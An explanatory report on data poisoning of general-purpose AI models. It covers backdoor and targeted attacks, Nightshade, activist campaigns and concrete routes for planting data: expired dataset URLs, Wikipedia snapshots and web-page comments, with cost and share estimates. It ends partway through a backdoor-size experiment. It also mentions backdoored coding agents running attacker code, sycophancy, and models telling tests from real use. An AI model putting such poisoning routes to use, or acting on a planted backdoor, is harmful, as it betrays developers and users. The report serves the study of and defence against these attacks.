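# Malicious data poisoning of general AI systems and the loss of programmer control

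## How a general AI system learns from data and what its developer controls

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, translating a contract or writing computer code. Most such systems today run on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The developer (the organisation or programmers who train the system and answer for its behaviour) has the model learn from data, most of which strangers wrote, rather than writing down how the system should respond to each request. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means deliberately placing data where a model will learn from it in order to change its behaviour against the developer's wishes. The developer could then lose control, meaning they could no longer notice, predict or undo what the system does.

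To write a conventional program for working out income tax, a programmer types in the bands, rates and exemptions. If the program overcharges somebody, another programmer can find the faulty line and correct it, and an outsider who wants a different result has to get at the code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of software with deep learning, the method behind general-purpose AI, in which a model learns from examples how to do a task. Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple calculating units. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function from text to text, with the weights as its parameters. The weights contain no line about tax that a programmer could look up and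 correct. The examples shape the weights and the weights determine the behaviour, so anyone who supplies examples has some influence on the behaviour without touching the code.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text that comes mostly from the web. Software first splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of "The quick brown fox", after which training should raise the probability of the correct next word, "jumps".

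The error at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens has an error of 10.37. If a model gives "jumps" a probability of one half, the error is 0.69, and if the probability is one, the error is zero. After each batch of predictions, the training software calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight very slightly in that direction. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

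All these small adjustments serve to bring down one quantity, the average prediction error over the whole collection. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives, written out for a collection of $N$ documents, it is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{|x_d|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x_d|}-\log p_\theta\left(x_{d,i}\mid x_{d,<i}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $|x_d|$ is the number of tokens in document $d$, and $p_\theta(x_{d,i}\mid x_{d,<i})$ is the probability the model gives to the document's $i$-th token after processing all the earlier ones. The formula averages the error over the tokens in each document, then averages those results over all documents.

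Each document has its own term in the outer sum. The formula does not include who wrote the document, why, or whether it is true, so an encyclopedia entry and an anonymous forum post enter the sum in the same way. Each adjustment to the weights also splits into one part per document, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats the gradient of one example's error (the direction and size of the weight change computed from that example) as the example's contribution to the update. The paper is about a later training stage, but the same arithmetic applies here.

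One document among billions contributes little to the average error that training minimises, but it may still strongly affect some predictions. Izzo (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that if a model could represent any function, the weights that minimise the error would give each next word a probability equal to the share of times it follows the same text in the training data. If a phrase occurs ten times and "jumps" follows it seven times, the ideal probability for "jumps" is 0.7. Most long sequences occur only once, so the ideal prediction is whatever comes next in that one document.

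A real model's probabilities only partly match the phrase counts in its training data. Izzo compared the two for the Pythia models, a family with published training data and sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights, far smaller than current commercial models. The probabilities matched the counts almost perfectly for 20% of a test sample, which he had balanced by phrase length and frequency. Agreement generally rose with model size and training, but the two still differed greatly for a long tail of phrases. Models also handle text that appears nowhere in their training data, for which counts give no prediction. The counts therefore show the direction in which a document shifts a model's probabilities, but they are a poor guide to what the finished model will do.

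The best public record of how a developer can check training text comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, released all the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers began with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. Their software discarded pages that were from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, too short or too long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English. It then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents, and scored those for topic and quality. The final pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, with web pages supplying 76.1% of the tokens. A person who spent one second on each document, without sleeping, would need more than 120 years to finish. None of the steps the paper describes for web pages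 establishes who wrote a page or whether its claims are right.

As far as outsiders can tell, other developers work in much the same way. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a small model built so that outsiders can audit the whole training run. It reports that roughly 80% of the training data came from the web and that the developers added only three filters to those the data's sources had already applied. For commercial models, the public gets an outline of the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, from sources that include Common Crawl, the company's own web crawler, private third-party datasets and material from users. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similar, and neither company lists the individual documents.

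A developer also cannot easily find out after training how a particular document affected the model. Measuring the effect exactly would require training the model again without that document and comparing the two versions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this infeasible because each document would need its own training run. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to pretrain on up to 1,024 specialised chips. Researchers therefore use approximations, which give the developer only an estimate of a document's effect, whereas a conventional programmer could trace a program's behaviour to a specific line of code.

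### Post-training

A newly pretrained model continues text, which doesn't necessarily help a user. Post-training, the later stages of training, uses example answers, preferences and rewards to turn the model into an assistant or agent.

In training on example answers, the developer collects requests with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, except that the error is counted only on the response. In training on preferences, people or other models choose the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers of the chosen kind more probable. In training on rewards, the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score may come from a model of human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the result.

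These stages use far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. These stages nonetheless strongly affect how a system behaves, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend. In one harmless case, a small training signal changed a widely used product. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, its models began mentioning goblins. According to company figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, use of the word rose by 175%, and an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for 2.5% of responses produced 66.7% of the mentions. A reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread beyond the personality. OpenAI, quoted by Gizmodo, explained that later training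 can reinforce a rewarded quirk elsewhere, especially when the model's own outputs are reused as training data.

Outsiders also contribute to post-training, though less than to pretraining. Anthropic may train on conversations that users report with its feedback buttons or otherwise agree to share. OpenAI uses conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings. Both companies also train on text that earlier models generated. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as its first model trained with significant supervision from other models. The supervising models also learned largely from the web.

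### What the system reads while in use

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. The text in the context window, the limited number of tokens that a model can process at once, changes from one conversation to the next. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, followed by the user's request, perhaps with an attached file or the contents of a web page. All of this reaches the model as tokens and affects the output, so text in the window can change what a system tells its users without any retraining. For instance, the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 include a notice about export controls, because the events happened after the model's training data ended. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduces the passage.

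An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as producing text. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. At each step, the model either replies or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, software adds the tool's output to the context, and the model chooses its next step based on the longer context. An agent booking a train might search for timetables, receive a page from a travel site, and pick a departure based on that page. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) lists email, calendars, databases, web search and other agents among the tools in common use. Compared with a chatbot, an agent takes in more text that neither its developer nor its user wrote, and a bad prediction can lead it to send a message or delete a file.

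### The developer's means of control

The developer can control a general AI system in seven ways: choosing its data, setting its training aims, giving it standing instructions, testing it, setting its permissions, retraining it and withdrawing it from use. Some of these depend much more than others on trusting what strangers wrote.

A developer has only limited control over the content of its training data. It can drop whole sources, filter the rest and repeat documents that score well (Ettinger and colleagues allowed up to seven repetitions), but it accepts nearly all of the individual documents unread. The developer also writes the error formula and designs the rewards, but these training aims can still depend on material from outsiders. In pretraining, the aim is to match the data, so a model that did this perfectly would reproduce whatever the data contains. Rewards can also be open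 to outside influence when they use public feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o with a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and The Decoder reports that this weakened the main reward and undermined earlier safeguards against excessive agreeableness. A reward from a program that checks a sum is much less exposed to outsiders, but only some tasks have answers that a program can check.

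The developer writes all of the standing instructions, but this does not guarantee that the model will follow them. Its tendency to follow instructions comes from training, and the standing instructions share the context window with text from everyone else.

Tests don't require trust in the training data, and they are the main way to find out whether that trust was justified. Anthropic's pre-release assessment includes a review of training data and an automated audit of behaviour. But a test only shows how the system handled the inputs that somebody thought to try, and OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user trials did not reveal a problem with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes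 a passing result harder to interpret.

Retraining can correct a fault if the developer has found the cause and has better data, but the new data usually comes from the same web. A fix can also come too late for a model already in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the root cause, and it showed the same tendency to mention goblins.

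Permissions depend least on the training data, because conventional software can enforce them from outside the model. An agent without access to a mailbox cannot send an email, whatever was in its training data, unless that software has a flaw. One common form of permission control is the sandbox, an isolated environment where a tool can run without affecting the wider system. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all four vendors it examined documented sandboxing, but only OpenAI supplied it as its own service, and the other three left customers to build it. Another is to ask a person to approve each action. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* notes that frequent requests wear people down, and that many programmers let coding agents act with little oversight. Permissions also have to be loose enough for the agent to be useful, which leaves room for mistakes such as sending the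 wrong email.

A developer can also withdraw a model without trusting its training data, but somebody has to notice the problem first. With GPT-4o, this happened quickly because the model's flattery was conspicuous. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the update that caused it to 25 April and the start of the rollback to 28 April. OpenAI could restore an earlier version because it ran the model on its own service. A developer that has released a model's weights for download can stop offering them, but it can't remove the copies already on other people's computers.

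## What counts as malicious data poisoning

Definitions of data poisoning differ mainly in how they treat motive. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) specifies that the adversary manipulates the data intentionally. Wilkowski points out in *AI poisoning* (2026) that another published definition leaves out motive.

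Data poisoning has three conditions: somebody intends to change a model's behaviour in a way its developer does not want, they use data to do it, and the model learns from that data. If any condition is missing, the developer has a different problem and needs a different remedy. None of the conditions requires malice, so a person can poison a model without meaning to hurt anyone.

### Testing the three conditions

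If a gardening website wrongly says that tomatoes grow best in deep shade and a model learns this, the model will give bad advice, but nobody has attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their guide, which covers only what adversaries do. Bias often arises by accident too. If most training photographs of nurses show women, an image generator will tend to draw nurses as women, although no photographer intended that.

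Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026), an article by three academics at Monash University, uses the term more loosely and lists jokes on Reddit among the things that can poison data. A joke can mislead a model, but if the writer only wanted to amuse people, the result is a misunderstanding, and calling it poisoning would class a large share of the web's authors as attackers.

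An honest mistake and a planted one with the same wording would have the same effect on the weights, because the error formula has no term for motive. Motive does affect what the developer should expect next. Honest mistakes are spread across many subjects and don't get harder to find when somebody looks for them. An attacker can concentrate on one subject, make the data look ordinary and try again after the developer has fixed the problem.

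Poisoned data can be accurate. Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies the examples but somebody else labels them. For example, an attacker can submit files to a security service that uses antivirus software to decide which ones are harmful. Every label may be correct and the examples can still push the model towards a mistake that the attacker wants, so checking the data for accuracy is not enough to rule out poisoning.

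An intruder who breaks into the developer's computers and edits the weights could produce the same behaviour as a poisoned dataset, but the developer would have to look for the cause outside the training data. Stealing the weights is a separate offence, because copying a model doesn't change the original's behaviour, though the thief may study the copy to plan other attacks.

The remaining condition, that the model learns from the data, separates poisoning from attacks on a finished system. In jailbreaking, a user words a request to get round the restrictions on a model's output. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads while in use. Neither changes the model's weights, so anyone who starts a new conversation gets the same model as before.

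People often confuse what a chatbot learned in training with what it finds through live search. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that declared him the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. That speed suggests they found the page through web search, despite the paper's title, because pretraining a large model takes weeks and the developer then has to post-train and test it before release.

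The difference affects how the hoax can be undone. If a chatbot finds the page through search, deleting the page will probably stop the claim once the search index is updated. Deletion doesn't change the weights of a model that has already learned the claim in training. The same page can also affect chatbots in both ways, since a developer's web crawler may later collect it to train the next model.

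### The NIST classes

Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into four classes. An imaginary app that identifies garden birds in photographs and learns from pictures the public sends in can illustrate all four.

*Availability poisoning* makes a model worse overall. The bird app confuses robins, crows and ducks so often that people stop using it. The name comes from computer security, where an attack on availability prevents people from using a service. Developers can usually detect this kind of poisoning through routine accuracy tests, but by then they may already have paid for the training.

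*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answers in a few chosen cases. For example, the app names every other bird correctly but calls one particular swan on a village pond a goose. A general accuracy test will miss this unless it happens to include that swan. Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

*Backdoor poisoning* gives the model a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the bird app, the model could learn to answer "penguin" whenever a yellow sticker appears anywhere in the photograph. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such attacks preserve accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A developer who tests the app on thousands of ordinary bird photographs would therefore have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

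According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. The attacker has to teach the app about the sticker and later get a sticker into a photograph. This account fits fixed marks well but is less convincing for language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these models process meaning, so an attacker can use a concept as the trigger instead of a fixed word. If the trigger were a topic, ordinary users could set it off by asking about it.

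*Model poisoning* means tampering with the model directly. For example, somebody with access to the app's weights could alter them so that it calls pigeons eagles. Researchers have mostly studied this in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send their weight changes to a central server. A dishonest participant can send a harmful change. Model poisoning counts as poisoning in NIST's broad sense, but it isn't necessarily data poisoning, because the attacker need not tamper with data.

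Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning describe what happens to the model's behaviour, while model poisoning describes how the attacker gains access, so the classes can overlap. An attacker who tampers with the weights can cause a general decline, a few chosen errors or a backdoor.

The classes also grew out of work on classifiers, programs that assign each input a label such as "spam" or "swan". The *Systematic Review* explains that researchers on classifiers call an attack targeted when the attacker wants to change a specific label, and untargeted when any wrong label will do. A language model writes passages of text, for which there may be no single right answer. If a poisoned model praised one brand of tea slightly too much, it would not be giving a wrong label or performing worse in general. The *Systematic Review* therefore describes each attack by the data the attacker alters,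 the trigger, the behaviour it produces and how the model is deployed.

Vassilev and colleagues add misuse as a possible goal of attacks on systems that generate text or images, meaning that the attacker wants to get around the developer's restrictions on the model's output. An attacker could do this by poisoning the training data to create a backdoor whose trigger removes those restrictions. Using the trigger would then be a form of jailbreak, but one that exploits a weakness someone planted rather than one the model already had.

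### From worm detectors to language models

The earliest poisoning attack that Vassilev and colleagues know of dates from 2006. It targeted a system that learned from suspicious network traffic to recognise worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers. Researchers showed that fake traffic could mislead the system about which features identified a worm. In 2008, another group did something similar to a spam filter, which then blocked more legitimate email. Both were availability attacks, and in both the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and the model, which is more than most real attackers know.

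Attackers have tried poisoning outside the laboratory. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also caused the security service VirusTotal to misclassify a family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) by submitting many similar samples of it. Vassilev and colleagues note that each of these systems kept learning from new data after its release. Attackers could therefore study a system before preparing their data.

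BadNets, a 2017 study of image classifiers, introduced backdoor poisoning. The researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The trained classifier then gave the label they had chosen to any image with the patch. Later researchers used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings to trigger backdoors in facial recognition systems.

Research on poisoning language systems began with similarly narrow tasks. In the earliest attacks that the *Systematic Review* covers, researchers used particular words or characters to make a language model misclassify a text. Other researchers planted backdoors in systems that detected toxic comments, translated sentences or answered questions. A spam filter can make only two kinds of mistake, letting spam through or blocking real mail. A general-purpose system can write almost anything, and an agent can also act,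 so an attacker has far more behaviours to choose from.

### Artists who alter their images

Data poisoners can be artists rather than criminals. In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago described Nightshade, a program that makes barely visible changes to pictures to disrupt image generators trained on them. They released it to the public in January 2024. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who could only add images to a generator's training data could change its response to everyday requests. They trained several models on poisoned data, including Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading image generator. Fewer than 100 altered images were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL drew for a chosen word. When the researchers combined 250 attacks on different words, it could no longer draw anything meaningful.

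Nightshade meets all three conditions. Its users want to change a model against its developer's wishes, they use their pictures to do it, and the pictures have no effect unless the model trains on them.

Glaze, an older tool, has a narrower purpose. University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* calls Glaze passive because it hinders a model from picking up an artist's style, whereas Nightshade actively corrupts what the model learns. According to Shan and colleagues, Glaze is meant to frustrate home users who train their own copy of a model on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist, while Nightshade is meant to corrupt the original model, which changes its behaviour for every user.

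TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) puts downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at more than 8.8 million. The idea has also spread beyond art. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes a typeface whose designers want to pollute unauthorised training on text. Monash University worked with the Australian Federal Police on Silverer, a tool that it would be odd to call malicious because it lets people alter their own photographs to prevent others from making deepfakes of them.

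Defenders of protective poisoning argue that artists have few other options. A website owner can post a notice asking AI companies not to collect its content, but Shan and colleagues observe that companies can ignore the notice and that owners cannot reliably tell when they do. Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's creators, calls opt-out lists a "mirage of consent" in the University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*. DailyAI quotes a statement in which the Nightshade team says it wants to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that companies would consider paying for licences, and denies wanting to break models. Thomson, who researches visual communication, suggests seeing poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users.

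The Week's *Nightshade* reports that Zhao compares poisoning images to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. On this view, the developer can avoid all harm by not using the pictures. Shan and colleagues similarly point out that if a developer detects the altered images and drops them from the training data, the artist has got what they wanted.

The weakness in the comparison is that someone other than the thief eats the lunch, since a company trains the model but its customers receive the wrong pictures. The damage can also reach other artists. When Shan and colleagues poisoned the phrase "fantasy art", requests for dragons and for the work of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan also produced the wrong pictures. A developer that obtained an altered picture in good faith, perhaps from a site that wrongly claimed to own it, would be harmed as much as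 one that ignored the artist's wishes.

The Monash academics are sympathetic to poisoning and think it could sometimes be ethical civil disobedience. But they concede that people trust AI systems too much, so corrupted outputs could add to the harms the poisoners oppose. They also warn that US or UK computer misuse laws might apply, although the legal position of individual users is unclear. Wilkowski doubts that such methods amount to resistance.

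The protection may also not work. In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, a method for detecting and removing these alterations. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and restored them to a form suitable for training. The researchers described this as a call to build better protection. The result weakens the argument that the benefit to an artist of using Nightshade justifies the risk to other people.

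Nightshade is data poisoning, but "malicious" is a poor description of an artist using it on their own work to discourage copying. The case for the artist is strongest when the effects are limited to the person who copied the work, as Glaze's largely are. It is weaker for Nightshade, which can change what millions of uninvolved people get from a model. The artist's motive makes little difference to the developer, since a well-meant alteration can be as hard to predict or undo as a hostile one.

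### Activists, propaganda and a developer's own model

Some activists want to damage AI models in general, whether or not the models used their work. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, encourages website owners to supply corrupted data to the crawlers that gather training text. The project says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it calls a threat to the human species (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The defence of Nightshade does not apply here, even though the project's members may be sincere, because their purpose is to cause damage and a developer cannot avoid it by respecting one artist's copyright.

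TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that such campaigns could harm bystanders. Models in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets and go through fewer security checks than the commercial chatbots the activists dislike. It is uncertain how much damage the activists can do, and their attempts to poison models may fail. Landymore notes that AI companies may be able to filter out Poison Fountain's data.

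Reported successes can be misleading too. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning. In the article's main example, coordinated groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on current web pages, so this, like the hot-dog hoax, may have happened without any model being trained on the false claim.

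Propaganda is harder to classify because the same text can be poisoning or not, depending on why somebody wrote it. If a government publishes false stories to influence foreign voters and a model also learns from them, the developer has bad data, but nobody set out to poison the model. If the government publishes them so that chatbots will repeat them, it does intend to influence the models, and the remaining question is whether they learn the stories or merely retrieve them. Commentators call this "grooming", though UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, cites research in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider usually needs evidence beyond the text, such as the publisher's internal plans.

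A developer that poisons its own model seems to fall outside the definition, since it isn't acting against its own wishes. Researchers do this openly and for good reason, as when Shan and colleagues had to train poisoned models to learn what Nightshade could do. *Data poisoning for dummies* points out that staff who collect and prepare data can also corrupt it, for instance as spies or out of ideological conviction. If an employee does this in secret, it is ordinary data poisoning by someone with unusually good access, because the organisation did not want it.

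Developers also build on models that other companies have trained. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can offer models that contain backdoors. The supplier knows about the backdoor, but the developer who adapts the model and is responsible for its behaviour does not. That developer could check every document in its own training data and find nothing wrong. NIST classes this as model poisoning because the attacker controls the whole model at the start.

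The hardest case to classify is a company whose leaders deliberately train a hidden behaviour into their own product and release it to the public. This is deception of users rather than data poisoning, because no outsider has overridden the developer's wishes. The methods and the harm to users can be the same in both cases, but the company knows what it put in and can look for it, while the developer of a poisoned model doesn't know what to look for.

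## How poisoned data gets into training and how much is enough

To poison a model, an attacker has to get enough data into its training set to change what the model learns. For years, researchers mostly assumed that attackers could get data in, and measured the amount needed as a share of the whole dataset. This made large models look safe, because even a tiny share of trillions of tokens is a lot of text. Experiments since 2023 have given reason to doubt this, although the experiments used models far smaller than current commercial ones.

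### Who can influence training data

People who write for the web are by far the largest group able to plant poisoned data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) notes that nobody needs permission to change a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill a personal website with a billion tokens. But a crawler may never visit the page, and if one does, the developer's filters may discard the text. Poison Fountain, the campaign that asks website owners to feed corrupted data to AI crawlers, depends on this route, and its effect on any model is unknown.

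People have more influence per word when they edit a source that many developers copy. Nearly every pretraining collection includes Wikipedia, for example, and developers often give it extra weight in training.

Many developers download a ready-made dataset for post-training, or a model that another organisation has already pretrained, instead of starting from raw web pages. The supplier decides what the dataset contains, and a developer who adopts a pretrained model may never see the data behind it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft concluded in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead coding agents to take malicious actions, including running an attacker's code. A small company that adapts a free model for its customers is probably more exposed to this risk than a large laboratory that pretrains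 its own.

Post-training also gives influence to the people who judge a model's answers. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested attacks on preference data and found that even a very small amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply post-training data, though researchers have studied less how feasible this is.

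Ordinary users can have a similar influence if the developer trains on their feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user who could only send prompts and vote answers up or down could change a model for everybody else. The votes taught the model invented facts, including false financial news, and made it more likely to write insecure code. Some developers do train on votes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In a service with a very large number of users, other people's votes might outweigh one person's and prevent this effect.

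Employees have the most reliable access to the training set because their data doesn't have to get past a crawler or spam filter. They are also few and known to the developer, unlike web authors. Landymore reports that, according to a source who spoke to The Register, the members of Poison Fountain work for major US AI companies. Their campaign targets crawlers from the outside, but if the source is right, some of the people who want to damage AI models work at the companies that train them.

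### Datasets that change after publication

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do to a model, and in most of them they assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could actually do this, starting with ten popular image datasets.

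The maintainers of such a dataset often don't distribute the pictures, because storage is expensive and the pictures may be private or under copyright. Instead, they publish a list of web addresses, usually with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. An address that led to a photograph of a lighthouse when the maintainers made the list may lead to something else after two years, especially if the website has a new owner. A developer who doesn't check would then train on the new picture with the old caption.

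The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 40,000 of 400 million) or in the larger COYO-700M. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% of every dataset and 0.79% of the most exposed one. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their web addresses had expired. In earlier experiments on image models, poisoning 0.01% of the data was often enough for an attack to work, although the attacker in those experiments could change the captions as well as the pictures.

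Text has a similar weakness. Developers generally train on a snapshot of Wikipedia, and moderators who undo a malicious edit on the live site can't remove it from existing copies. Vandalism lasts only a few minutes on average, so few bad edits should end up in a snapshot by chance. Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could deliberately get many more in. By their estimate, which Souly and colleagues quote, an attacker could have manipulated up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for pretraining language models.

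These figures describe what an attacker could have done, and the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six adopted integrity checks, in which software compares each download with a digital fingerprint of the original file. The checks also reject pictures that somebody has merely resized or cropped. They can't detect a file that was already malicious when the maintainers first collected it, and a developer faces that risk with every new page from a web crawler.

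### Comments under web pages

The developers of Olmo 3 discarded most of the web documents they started with. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether most text planted in web page comments would be discarded too. Comments let a stranger add text to a page without owning the site or knowing whether any developer will use it.

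A comment ends up in a training set only if the page includes comments, the software that converts the page to plain text keeps them, and the developer's filters keep the page. Graf and colleagues estimated the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps had succeeded, and multiplied the results.

They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl collection. For the later steps they used saved copies of pages, so as not to disturb real websites, and replaced the existing comments with short texts of their own. The conversion to plain text kept 71.9% of these. The researchers then applied the filters from Olmo 3. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of what was left, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all of them. The full estimate is

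$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

which is 0.13%, or about one crawled page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

The filters removed most of the pages, but they did not check for planted comments. They evaluate each page as a whole, so whether a comment gets through depends largely on the article above it. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% when the researchers left the original comments in place, a difference they did not consider meaningful.

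Graf and colleagues compare their estimate of 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. On these figures, an attacker posting comments could reach about twice as large a share of documents as one who controlled every Wikipedia article. The comparison is rough, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before any filtering, whereas the 0.067% is a share of the finished collection. A comment of a few dozen words is also a small part of its page, and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, which makes it more influential than its share of documents suggests. Even so, the comparison supports the researchers' main point that protecting a few famous sources leaves a great deal of training data open to strangers.

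The 0.13% is also based on an attacker reaching every page with comments, which is unrealistic. In a wider count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. Spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page would also block some attempts. The figure could instead be too low for developers whose filters are looser than Olmo 3's, the only ones Graf and colleagues tested. Commercial crawlers may also visit different pages than Common Crawl does.

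Advertisers can put text on other people's websites too, so the researchers ran the same analysis on automatically placed advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, they found no text advertisements, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load. They then loaded 10,000 pages in full. Most of the advertisements appeared in sealed frames that the text extraction can't read, which happens to keep their text out of training data. The little text outside the frames came from the advertising software itself.

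Developers training models on a language with little text online are more exposed to poisoning, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the training data. Graf and colleagues also note that developers who publish their data and tools, as the Olmo team does, give an attacker more to study. The same openness allowed outsiders to measure the risk.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

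Getting a few malicious documents into a training set matters only if a few are enough to poison the model. Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard dataset for each size had about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so these datasets ranged from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random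 positions, and trained every version three times with different random settings to account for chance.

The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared, but write normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training the model first. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely options. Gibberish therefore scores higher than sensible prose. They gave each model 300 passages, with and without the phrase, and counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50.

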